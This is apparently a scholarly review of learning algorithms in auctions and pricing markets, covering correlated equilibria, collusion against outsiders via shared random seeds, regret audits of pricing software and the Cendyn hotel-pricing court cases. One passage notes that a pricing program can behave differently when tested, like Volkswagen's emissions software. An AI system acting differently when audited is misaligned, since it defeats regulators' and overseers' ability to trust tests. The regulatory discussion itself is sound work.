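The theorem of Kolumbus and Nisan does not establish whether play settles. Deng, Hu and their co-authors found that this depends on how many bidders share the highest value. With three or more, the bidders' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. With two, the share of rounds in which they play a Nash equilibrium approaches one, although their strategies may keep changing. When only one bidder has the highest value, play may never converge, but the proof uses an algorithm that always picks the bid with the best past record, which does not guarantee low regret.

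When values are private, gradient learners also appear to reach more competitive outcomes than the CCE guarantee suggests. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) extend semicoarse equilibrium to this setting in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*. In many of the auctions they computed, the set of possible outcomes shrank towards the competitive one as the bids became more finely spaced, even for some distributions of values where the CCE set stays large. They have no general proof of convergence.

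Second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, are worse for the auctioneer. Economists like this format because no bidder can gain by misstating its value. But when Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights bidders with values of 1 and 0.5, the winner paid only about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would pay if both bid their true values. The bidder with the lower value soon loses every round. All its bids then earn zero, so learning no longer shifts it toward higher bids, and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5.

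Once the first bidder always bids above 0.5, the second cannot profit from winning, and the first already pays whatever the second bids. The outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and involves no correlation, so even a guarantee of no swap regret does not exclude it.

### Owners who mislead or pay learning agents

In a second-price auction, an owner can gain by misreporting its value to its own bidding agent. If the owner's true value is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.5, the agent loses every auction when the owner reports honestly. If the owner reports a value of 1 instead, the agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27. In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan find no lasting gain from misreporting, because the price is already close to the second-highest value.

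Misreporting can hurt the auctioneer badly when there are two items. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated an auction for two advertising slots, one of which brings twice as many clicks as the other. Two multiplicative-weights agents with the same value raised their bids almost together until the price reached half their value. At that point, one agent did just as well by taking the worse slot for free, so it dropped its bid to 0 and the bids began to climb again.

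| Who bids | Auctioneer's share of the total value |
| --- | --- |
| Players in Nash equilibrium | 33% |
| Learning agents with honest owners | 31% |
| Learning agents whose owners misreport in equilibrium | 11% |

When owners reported their true values, standard learners reached a correlated outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, but the auctioneer lost little revenue. Most of the auctioneer's loss came from owners misreporting their values. In the owners' equilibrium, one reports the highest value it can and the other reports about 54 per cent of its true value. Each would rather be the one that exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that closely fits the simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive it from theory.

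Outsiders sometimes gain from such manipulation. The companion paper *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) models two firms that choose how much to produce. Each firm has an incentive to understate its costs to its own agent, because the agent then produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less. In an example with a unit cost of 0.50, the market price falls from 0.67 to 0.60 when both firms do this. Buyers benefit, while each firm's profit falls by more than a quarter.

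Agents can also pay each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each owner set a rule under which its agent pays another agent depending on what both just did. In a second-price auction, an agent that always loses earns nothing whatever it bids, so a tiny payment is enough to make it prefer a bid of 0. The winner then gets the item almost free. They prove that such auctions have equilibria in which the auctioneer's revenue vanishes, with any number of bidders. They also show that owners generally have an incentive to start paying if there are no payments. In a first-price auction with two bidders, payments lead to low but positive revenue.

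### Two players against a third

In the following three-player game, even the swap-regret guarantee fails to protect the player who loses. A and B each choose heads or tails, and C makes a guess. If A and B match and C guessed the other side, C pays 1 to each of them. Otherwise nobody pays. C's expected payment depends on how A and B coordinate:

| How A and B choose | C pays if it guesses heads | C pays if it guesses tails |
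| --- | --- | --- |
| Each flips its own coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both follow one hidden coin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both always choose heads | 0.00 | 2.00 |

If A and B choose independently, C can hold its expected loss to at most 0.50. Let A choose heads with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. C's expected loss is $2pq$ if it guesses tails and $2(1-p)(1-q)$ if it guesses heads. The product of these losses is $4p(1-p)q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/4, so the smaller loss is at most 1/2. C therefore loses at most 0.50 per round on average in any Nash equilibrium.

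With a hidden coin, C loses 1 per round on average, and the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. A player told to choose heads knows that its partner was told the same. It earns 0.50 on average by obeying and nothing by switching, because the two would no longer match. C has no useful information and loses the same amount on average whichever guess it makes, so none of the three has any swap regret.

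In the pricing market, requiring low swap regret protected buyers because a seller could tell from its own price when it could gain by undercutting its rival. A and B, however, have the same interests, so what each can infer from its advice gives it a reason to follow that advice.

Guarantees that sound stronger do not help C either. For every player, heads and tails are each the better choice in some circumstances, so no action is dominated, and Nisan and Zerah's theorem on domination-avoiding learners excludes nothing. Semicoarse equilibria include every correlated equilibrium, so the limits on gradient learners exclude nothing here either.

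C's low regret still limits its losses. In any CCE, C loses no more than the average loss from its two fixed guesses, which equals the share of rounds in which A and B match. C therefore loses as much under the hidden coin as it can in any CCE.

The coin doubles what A and B can secure against the best possible opponent. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) proves that a team of two can do no better than double when every player has two actions and the team's payoffs are never negative. With $n$ players, all but one of them on the team, and $m$ actions each, the limit is a factor of $m^{n-2}$. A team of three with ten actions each could therefore secure up to a hundred times as much by coordinating its random choices.

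### Where a hidden coin could come from

C must not be able to predict the coin. Hart and Mas-Colell's answer for the pricing market was that a shared history can replace a mediator, but C sees that history too. If A and B share nothing else and make any further random choices privately, their next choices are independent given the history. C could therefore hold its expected loss to 0.50 in each round if it inferred everything possible from the history.

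A standard learner does not do this. Suppose A and B alternate, both choosing heads in one round and tails in the next, which is easy for an observer to predict. Over time the two fixed guesses give C the same loss, so if C uses exponential weights, it guesses each side about half the time and loses slightly more than 1 per round. An algorithm with low swap regret has the same weakness, because C's random guess contains no information about the pattern. C could learn this pattern with an algorithm that takes the previous round into account, but A and B could then switch to a longer pattern.

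Ordinary learners may come to coordinate without a prearranged plan. Suppose all three players use exponential weights with the same small learning rate and update on expected payoffs. Heads is better for A when B is more likely than C to choose heads, and better for B when A is more likely than C to choose heads. If all three start close to even odds, a small calculation shows that any difference between A's and B's leanings fades, while any leaning they share swings back and forth by growing amounts, with C always following behind. These learners therefore move away from the independent equilibrium. C's average loss is still undetermined, because C loses heavily while it lags but almost nothing once it has caught up.

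If C uses the whole history, A and B need a shared secret to coordinate against it. They can create one if C sees their moves imperfectly, by turning the past moves hidden from C into shared random bits. The supply of these bits limits how much they can coordinate. Gossner and Tomala studied this problem in 2007, and *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) simplified and extended their results.

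For example, suppose C learns nothing about every third round, including its own loss. In that round, A and B each flip their own coin, and C loses 0.50 on average. They then use A's hidden move as their shared coin in the next round and B's in the one after. C loses 1 in each of those two rounds, so its average loss per round is at least 0.83.

A and B can use cryptography to share a secret even if C sees every move. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013), players exchange an encrypted random seed through their ordinary moves, then use it to generate matching choices that look random to anyone without the seed. This works if public-key encryption is secure and all players have limited computing power. Halpern and colleagues designed the method to punish a player that departs from an agreed plan, but the same shared seed would work for A and B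 here. It is a deliberate protocol, and nothing suggests that simple learners would discover it.

Software agents have an easier option, since their developer can give them the same secret seed before they start, or they can send each other private messages. The 2017 paper *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* treats these as separate cases and notes that a team that can communicate during play can achieve everything that a team with only a shared signal can, and sometimes more.

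### Training agents towards an equilibrium

Researchers also use correlated equilibria as targets when they train agents. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can play safe by preparing for the worst the opponent could do. With more players, the agent has to assume that everyone else will collude against it. That assumption is accurate for C, but *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) argues that it is too pessimistic for a general theory and proposes learned correlated play as a better basis for designing game-playing algorithms.

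Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) developed a training method called joint policy-space response oracles, or JPSRO, in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*. It keeps a growing list of policies for each player, where a policy is a complete way of playing the game. Each cycle has three steps:

1. The method estimates the payoffs for every combination of policies on the lists.
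2. It computes a CE or CCE of the game in which players choose among those policies.
3. It trains new policies that do as well as possible against that equilibrium, and adds them to the lists.

Training stops when no player could earn more with a new policy. A CCE requires only one new policy per player in each cycle, whereas a CE may require a different response to each policy it could recommend.

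In other methods, each agent learns from its own experience in a Markov game, where the players' actions also change the situation they face next. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *V-Learning* that such agents can learn a CE or CCE from an amount of experience that does not grow with the number of possible action combinations. After training, the agents need a shared random seed to reproduce the equilibrium. If A and B keep this seed from C, it can serve as their hidden coin. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding a CCE whose policies do not change over time is computationally hard, even with two players, and gave a learning method for policies that do change.

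A game can have many equilibria, and the designer's rule for choosing among them determines what happens to C. One common rule maximises the players' total payoff. Another maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible outcomes. Marris and colleagues proposed a similar measure that is easier to compute. In the three-player game, the choice of rule has these effects:

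| What the rule maximises | Equilibrium it selects | C's loss per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total payoff of A and B | One hidden coin for A and B | 1.00 |
| Total payoff of all three | None in particular | 0 to 1.00 |
| Entropy | A separate coin for each player | 0.50 |
| C's payoff | For example, everyone always chooses heads | 0 |

Adding C's payoff to the total does not protect C, because A and B together gain exactly what C pays, so the total is always zero. Entropy does not include C's losses either. Maximizing it halves the damage only because, in the most random way to play this game, the players also choose independently.

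The same problem arises in the auction with two equal bidders. If a designer maximises the bidders' total profit over all CCEs, the auctioneer receives 26 per cent of the item's value. Adding the auctioneer's revenue to the total does not help, because profit and revenue always add up to 1. The designer could protect the auctioneer by giving revenue more weight than profit. Accepting only correlated equilibria would also work in the auction, but not in the three-player game.

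An outsider is even worse off if training treats it as part of the environment. As a player, C can adjust its guesses, and the equilibrium conditions limit its loss to 1. Suppose instead that C is a customer who always guesses heads, and only A and B learn. Both learn to choose tails, and C loses 2 every round.

A designer can choose the equilibrium without controlling the learning algorithms. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) proved that a mediator that watches the players and offers them small payments can guide them to an equilibrium of its choice while its average payment per round falls to zero. Its total spending must still grow with the number of rounds, because no fixed budget is enough. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) extends the idea to a mediator that starts without knowing the players' payoffs and infers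 them from how the players respond to payments.

The method works for harmful equilibria as well as good ones. A mediator that favoured A and B could privately send them the result of a coin flip and pay them to follow it until they had learned to do so. Feldman and colleagues noted in 2016 that a larger set of equilibria makes worse outcomes possible, but may also let whoever writes the software choose a better one.

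In small games, a computer can list every combination of actions and find the best CE or CCE by linear programming. For large games, Monnot and Piliouras cite a 2015 result of Barman and Ligett that it can be computationally hard to find any CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one. A designer may then have to accept whatever equilibrium the learners reach.

The choice may also matter less in games without special structure. When Monnot and Piliouras generated small games at random, many had the same best and worst total cost under CCEs as under Nash equilibria, and large differences were rare. They measured only the players' costs, so their results do not show how often an outsider would suffer.

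### When correlation gains nothing

A hidden coin is useless in one important family of games. In these games, each player deals separately with every other player but chooses one action that applies to all these dealings, and each dealing is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Cai and Daskalakis (2011) proved in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* that under no-regret learning in these games, the players' long-run action frequencies, taken separately, approach a Nash equilibrium.

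The proof is short. Let $\sigma$ be any CCE, and let $x$ be the play that results if every player keeps the same frequencies but chooses independently. Because each player's payoff is a sum over pairs, the payoff from a fixed action depends only on how often each of the others uses each action. It does not depend on whether the others coordinate. Therefore, for every player $i$,

$$u_i(\sigma) \ge \max_{a_i'} u_i(a_i', x_{-i}) \ge u_i(x).$$

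The first inequality is the CCE condition, and the second holds because no mixture of actions can beat the best single one. Both $u_i(\sigma)$ and $u_i(x)$ sum to zero over all players because the game is zero-sum, so both inequalities are equalities for every player. Independent play with the same frequencies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and each player earns the same as in the CCE.

A small change puts the three-player game in this family. Let C pay A 1 whenever C's guess differs from A's choice, and pay B 1 whenever it differs from B's choice, whether or not A and B match. If C guesses at random, it loses 1 per round on average whatever A and B do. A hidden coin only makes the payments more variable, so that C pays either 0 or 2 each round.

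In the original game, C pays A only if B has made the same choice, so the payment depends on all three actions at once. First-price auctions are also outside the family, because the auctioneer's revenue is the higher of the two bids, which can't be written as one amount that depends only on the first bid plus another that depends only on the second.

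## Testing a seller's price record for regret

A regulator that finds two sellers repeating the prices 3, 3, 3, 8 may have no agreement or threat to point to. Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, told Quanta Magazine that "it's very hard for a regulator to come in" and object in that case. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes swap regret as another basis for objecting. The paper defines a seller as competitive if the seller's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, and it provides a statistical test for this that needs only the seller's own records, not its source code.

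### A standard that one seller can meet alone

Swap regret is calculated with rivals' prices held fixed, so a seller can keep it low whether its rivals undercut it, collude or price at random. Algorithms that keep it low exist even for sellers that see only their own sales, so Hartline and colleagues argue that a regulator can reasonably demand low swap regret of every seller. If all sellers comply, prices in the markets described above end up close to the competitive level.

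The standard also allows sellers to use private information. Hotels in a business district face more demand during the week, so their prices rise and fall together without any collusion. Swap regret does not penalise this correlation. If a hotel charges 200 on weekdays and 120 at weekends, the auditor compares 200 with other prices over the weekdays only, and does not need to know why the hotel uses two prices.

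Inspecting the pricing program is less reliable. It is hard to tell from a neural network's code how it will behave, and a program can behave differently when someone is testing it. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software kept emissions low in tests but not on the road. According to Hartline and colleagues, Chassang and Ortner propose that each seller attach a "pricing wrapper" to its program, a monitoring algorithm that makes the combination satisfy a no-regret condition. The wrapper acts while the seller is setting prices, whereas the audit examines the record afterwards.

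### From the record to a verdict

A seller's sales figures show how much it sold at the price it posted, but regret depends on what it would have sold at other prices. The test gets this information from randomness in the seller's own pricing. In each round, the seller's program draws a price from a list of probabilities, which can be very uneven, and logs the probabilities, the price and the sales. The auditor then takes four steps:

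1. Estimate sales at every price in every round. For the price the seller posted, divide its sales by the probability of posting that price. For every other price, enter zero.
2. Calculate the seller's swap regret for each unit cost it might have.
3. Take the lowest regret that any plausible cost gives.
4. Add a margin for estimation error, and fail the seller if the result is above a set limit.

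The estimates in the first step are right on average, though wrong in any single round. Suppose a seller posts 7 with probability 1/50 and sells one unit each time. The auditor enters 50 units for each round at 7 and zero for every other round, which averages one unit per round.

With $\pi^t(p)$ for the probability of posting $p$ in round $t$ and $\hat x^t(p)$ for estimated sales at that price, the regret for an assumed cost $c$ is

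$$\hat R(c) = \sum_{p} \max_{q} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^t(p)\bigl[(q-c)\,\hat x^t(q) - (p-c)\,\hat x^t(p)\bigr].$$

Regulators rarely know a seller's unit cost, so the test searches over possible costs and gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. The search adapts a 2015 method by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, who inferred how much advertisers valued clicks by assuming that their bids had low external regret. It is quick because the gain from switching from one price to another is linear in $c$, which makes $\hat R(c)$ convex and piecewise linear.

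The record 3, 3, 3, 8 shows how the search works. Both sellers posted these prices, and the buyer's behaviour is known, so nothing needs estimating. The table gives one seller's total swap regret over the four rounds:

| Assumed unit cost | Regret from the three rounds at 3 | Regret from the round at 8 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
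| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Any cost from 1 to 3 explains the price of 3, because undercutting to 2 would not have raised the seller's profit. At a higher cost, the seller lost money on each sale at 3 and would have earned more by pricing too high to sell. The price of 8 makes sense only if the cost is at least 6. No single cost explains both prices, so the regret never falls below 1.5, or 0.375 per round. This is a third of the regret at the true cost of zero, but still clearly positive.

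A steady high price is easier to explain by a higher cost. If both sellers had posted 8 in all four rounds, a cost of 6 would have reduced the regret to zero. The price of 1.78 that Q-learning sellers often reached in the benchmark market would be the competitive price if a unit cost 1.35 instead of 1. The test can flag steady high prices only if the regulator can rule out such costs.

In the 2025 refinement of the test, Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Two Q-learning sellers without memory, with unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20, usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.30 plausible. They recommend investigating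 the market to narrow the range of plausible costs, and add that regulators could require software suppliers to log the costs that sellers enter.

### How much data the test needs

In his 2026 review, Hartline gives the number of rounds that is enough for a reliable verdict:

$$n = O\left(\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\,\bar r}\right)^{2} \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $\alpha$ the smallest probability with which the seller posts any price, and $\delta$ the chance of a wrong verdict. The test should pass sellers with regret of at most $\bar r$ and fail those with regret above $2\bar r$.

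Take 15 prices, a 5 per cent chance of error, and a value of $\bar r$ equal to 5 per cent of the highest price. If we ignore constant factors, the formula gives:

| Smallest probability of any price | Share of rounds with a random price | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 15% | 5 billion |
| 0.001 | 1.5% | 500 billion |
| 0.0001 | 0.15% | 50 trillion |

Even 5 billion rounds would take about 160 years at one price per second. A seller that explores more needs fewer rounds but gives up profit. Hartline and colleagues prove that any good algorithm can produce suitable records if it sometimes picks a price uniformly at random. They also prove that these random picks add at most $k\alpha$ times the highest price to the algorithm's regret. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that bound is 15 per cent of the highest price, three times the seller's target regret. The actual loss would usually be smaller,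 since random prices still earn something.

The formula may greatly overstate the data needed. Its proof allows for the largest possible error, about $1/\alpha$, in every round, although errors that large are rare when $\alpha$ is small. A proof based on the typical size of the errors would probably replace $1/\alpha^2$ with something closer to $1/\alpha$. Hartline and colleagues leave a better bound as an open problem and consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

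For now, the safety margin makes the formal test impractical even in the paper's own simulation, where sellers chose among 19 prices for a million rounds and explored 1 per cent of the time. The reported regrets of 0.012 and 0.003 leave out this margin. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 150, although no price was above 0.95. The formal test would therefore have failed every seller, including competitive ones.

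### What the refined test relaxes

The original test requires every price to have some chance of being posted in every round. Sellers may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The refined test lets them do so but assumes the worst case for the seller, which is that an unused price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller might have posted. If there is no such lower price, the test assumes that every buyer would have bought.

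This adds at most a cent per unit to the estimated regret of a seller that uses 2.99 and never 3.00. But suppose both sellers in the small market always post 2. Neither has any regret, yet the auditor must assume that a price of 8 would also have won half the sales. The estimated regret is then at least 3 per round, whatever the seller's cost. So sellers must still try high prices occasionally to show that those prices sell less.

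The refinement also helps sellers that did not log their probabilities. If a program changes its prices slowly, as multiplicative weights does with a small learning rate, an auditor can estimate the probabilities from how often it posted each price in nearby rounds. Nobody has yet designed a test of whether a program changes slowly enough.

Both versions evaluate only what a seller did, not what its program might have done. For example, a program that secretly flips a coin at the start to decide whether to collude passes if the coin leads it to compete. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test based on the records alone can reliably estimate such a program's average regret over both outcomes.

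### Why external regret is too weak a standard

An auditor that checked only external regret would pass the price record 3, 3, 3, 8, even if it used the seller's true cost of zero. It would also pass the coarse correlated equilibrium whose prices average 74 per cent of the monopoly price.

Private information makes external regret even less informative. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can recognise buyers who value both sellers' products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. This earns it about 0.178 per round, while the best fixed price would earn about 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it could earn about 8 per cent more from the other buyers by charging them 0.60. Swap regret detects this failure to compete for the other buyers, but external regret does not, because the seller's profit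 from recognising the low-value buyers offsets what it loses on the rest.

A rival can also steer a learner that meets only the weaker standard. In the market that Hartline and colleagues built to show this, each seller posts 1, 2 or 3, and the competitive price is 2. Seller 2 uses a mean-based algorithm. Seller 1 posts 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100 rounds. Here is what Seller 2 would have earned in total from each fixed price:

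| Seller 2's fixed price | After 1,000 rounds | After 2,100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 385 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,653 |
| 3 | just under 385 | 1,656 |

Seller 2 posts 1 in the first phase, then switches to 3 soon after Seller 1 does. Posting 2 would now earn it 0.075 more per round, but that price starts 85 behind. Catching up would take more than 1,130 rounds, and the game ends before then.

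Seller 1 earns about 2,645 and Seller 2 about 1,656, compared with 2,583 and 1,617 at the competitive price. Neither has external regret, but both have swap regret, because Seller 1 would have earned more by posting 2 each time it posted 1, and Seller 2 by posting 2 each time it posted 3. The harm to buyers is small here, since the average price rises only from 2 to 2.05. The example shows that an external-regret audit can miss steering, but it doesn't show how much steering would cost buyers in practice.

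### Honest sellers that fail, and high prices that pass

A seller that optimises poorly has high regret and fails the audit even if it never meant to collude. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain. But poor optimisers may charge too little. The short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers, for example, priced barely above cost. An auditor who knew their costs would fail them, and they would have to raise their prices to pass.

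A milder rule would make the test voluntary. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* suggests safe harbours that would give legal protection to algorithms that pass such tests. A seller that charges low prices but fails the test through carelessness would lose that protection without necessarily breaking the law.

Changing costs are a harder problem, because the test assumes a seller's cost stays fixed. Suppose both sellers had a unit cost of 1 in the three rounds priced at 3 and 6 in the round priced at 8. Their prices would then be competitive in every round, but the test would give a regret of 1.5. An earlier test for procurement auctions, by Chassang and three co-authors, allows costs to vary, but it covers only deviations that change all of a firm's bids by the same proportion, and it requires every firm's bids.

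The audit also rules out anticipating rivals' reactions when setting prices, which many businesses would consider normal. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit comes close to imposing that order, and Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence. A seller that uses software can at least comply, by installing an algorithm that ignores how its rivals will react.

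In other cases, prices stay high even though a seller passes the audit. A learner with no swap regret passes against a rival that draws its prices from a fixed distribution, while buyers pay almost three quarters of the monopoly price. The rival would fail, so the audit protects buyers here only if it covers both sellers. In larger markets, it may not need to cover every seller. The theorem of Maiti and colleagues implies that two compliant sellers are enough if at least three sellers offer the same product and have equal costs.

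Even if every player complies, the audit does not protect every outsider. In the three-player game, all three players would pass even when A and B use a hidden coin to double C's loss.

### Looking for punishment instead

Harrington's definition of collusion suggests a different test, which is to force a price cut, as in the Q-learning experiments, and look for punishment. The two tests can give opposite results:

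| Behaviour | Swap regret, if costs are known | Response to a forced price cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sellers post 8 and start a price war after any cut | High | Price war |
| Both sellers repeat 3, 3, 3, 8 whatever happens | High | None |
| One seller always overprices by mistake | High for that seller | None from that seller |
| Sellers of similar products hold the competitive price by best-replying to each other's last price | None | Prices fall, then recover |

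In the last row, the sellers are competitive but appear to punish the price cut. When one seller lowers its price, the other's most profitable price also falls, and both prices then return to where they started. The Q-learning experiments raised a similar difficulty, since prices there recovered after almost any disturbance. A rival's price cut is therefore stronger evidence of punishment if it goes below the price that would maximize the rival's immediate profit.

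A punishment test reveals more than a regret test about why prices are high, which matters for proving collusion. According to Chassang and Ortner, US courts have since 2007 required plaintiffs to have evidence beyond similar pricing that an agreement is plausible before they can demand a firm's private documents. They believe statistical screens could help plaintiffs meet this requirement. High swap regret alone would be weak evidence of an agreement, because a careless seller has it too.

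The punishment test is harder to carry out because a record of steady prices contains no price cuts, so it can't show whether rivals would punish one. Running the pricing programs in a simulated market avoids this problem, but Hartline and colleagues object that the programs take too many possible inputs to test more than a small fraction of them, and that the simulation may not resemble the real market.

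An investigator could use the random prices that the regret audit requires to see how rivals respond to brief price cuts. Whenever a seller happened to draw a low price, the investigator could compare its rivals' next prices with their usual ones. This would not show how rivals respond to a seller that keeps undercutting them.

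## Shared pricing software in the courts

A regret audit or a forced price cut can give a regulator evidence that sellers are not competing. In an American court, that evidence does not prove price-fixing, because the main statute applies only to agreements. The recent cases about pricing software therefore depend on whether rivals that use the same program have agreed on anything.

### The agreement requirement

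Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement, and they condemn only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, meaning that judges do not consider its effects. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harms against the benefits.

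In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel software, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how plaintiffs can prove an unwritten agreement. Circumstantial evidence is enough, but in addition to parallel prices, plaintiffs need "plus factors", such as evidence that the firms had a motive to conspire, acted against their own interests, or exchanged assurances as a traditional cartel would.

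Parallel prices do little to prove an agreement because they can have innocent causes. Two petrol stations on the same corner may raise their prices together because wholesale petrol costs more. Each may also keep its price high because it expects the other to match any cut. Lawyers call this mutual restraint conscious parallelism, and it is lawful even though buyers pay as much as they would under a cartel. Donald Turner, who later led the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, gave the classic reason in 1962: a court that condemned the stations could not tell them what to do instead, short of setting their prices or ordering them to ignore each other.

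Regret measures something close to acting against one's own interests, which the Third Circuit describes as conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. A seller with high regret has passed up profit it could have earned against the same rival prices. But the court also notes that in a market with few sellers, motive and missed profits may show only that the sellers watch each other. Plaintiffs in such markets usually need evidence of some contact or common plan.

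Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the Court of Justice defined these practices as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt intelligently to their rivals' conduct. Under the court's later case law, a concerted practice requires some direct or indirect contact between firms. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

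The wider term matters most when rivals deal through a shared platform. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3 per cent cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. Agencies could offer larger discounts, but this took extra technical steps. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that an agency which knew of the message had taken part, unless it had distanced itself, for instance by objecting. Staying silent and continuing to use the system could therefore be enough. But the message was essential, and two separate learning programs send no such message.

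### The same software in Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Cendyn, a technology company, licenses a program called GuestRev that recommends hotel room rates at least once a day. Guests in Las Vegas and in Atlantic City sued Cendyn and the casino-hotels that used the program. In both cases the trial judge dismissed the claims before any evidence was gathered, and the appeals courts had to decide whether the guests' allegations, if true, could amount to an antitrust violation.

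The guests' main theory in both cities was a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Cendyn as the hub, its licence agreements with the hotels as the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels as the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers.

The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) was the first federal appeals decision on algorithmic pricing. The plaintiffs, Las Vegas hotel guests, alleged that every hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy, and that the software took in competitors' public prices. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. On appeal they dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves and argued only that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised prices.

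The court therefore assumed that each hotel had chosen the software independently. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm with several competing clients. Those clients may all learn that guests want a later check-out and all charge for it, but they still compete just as hard for guests. The licences also did not limit what a hotel could charge. The court distinguished a 1960 case in which car dealers had circulated a non-binding price list. That list was illegal because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point for their prices, whether or not they always followed it.

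The US antitrust agencies had urged courts to go further. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that a supplier can invite competitors to act together, and that a competitor can accept by signing up for the software, without any direct contact between rivals. The Ninth Circuit instead treated it as insufficient even that a hotel knew its rivals used the program. In October 2025, the American Antitrust Institute announced a brief asking the full court to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The ruling stood, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026.

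On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City guests' case proceed. The guests had kept their claim of an agreement among the hotels, and they alleged that the software processed the competing hotels' private, real-time data together. They also alleged that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it. The court considered these allegations enough to infer an agreement among the hotels. It did not require the guests to explain how the algorithm combined the data, because they could not find that out without access to Cendyn's records.

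| | Ninth Circuit, Las Vegas | Third Circuit, Atlantic City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Private data sent to Cendyn | Yes | Yes |
| Private data used to advise rivals | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | 90%, also attributed to Cendyn |
| Overriding a recommendation | Needs permission | Needs permission, is for "extreme circumstances", and counts in a score |
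| When hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Dismissed | Proceeds |

Lawyers disagree about whether the decisions conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls them largely reconcilable because the Atlantic City guests alleged the facts that were missing in the Las Vegas case. Alston & Bird (2026) see a split between the courts. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict that may bring the issue to the Supreme Court.

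Arnold & Porter have the better case on the legal rule. The Ninth Circuit wrote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels, and it accepted that an agreement to follow the recommendations would be illegal. But the judges read similar facts differently. The 90 per cent figure could mean that the Las Vegas hotels trusted the software or found it convenient, but in Atlantic City it supported an inference that the hotels had agreed to follow it. The Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel switching from filling rooms to maximising profit, while the Third Circuit found it suspicious that casino-hotels left rooms empty, because empty rooms also mean fewer gamblers.

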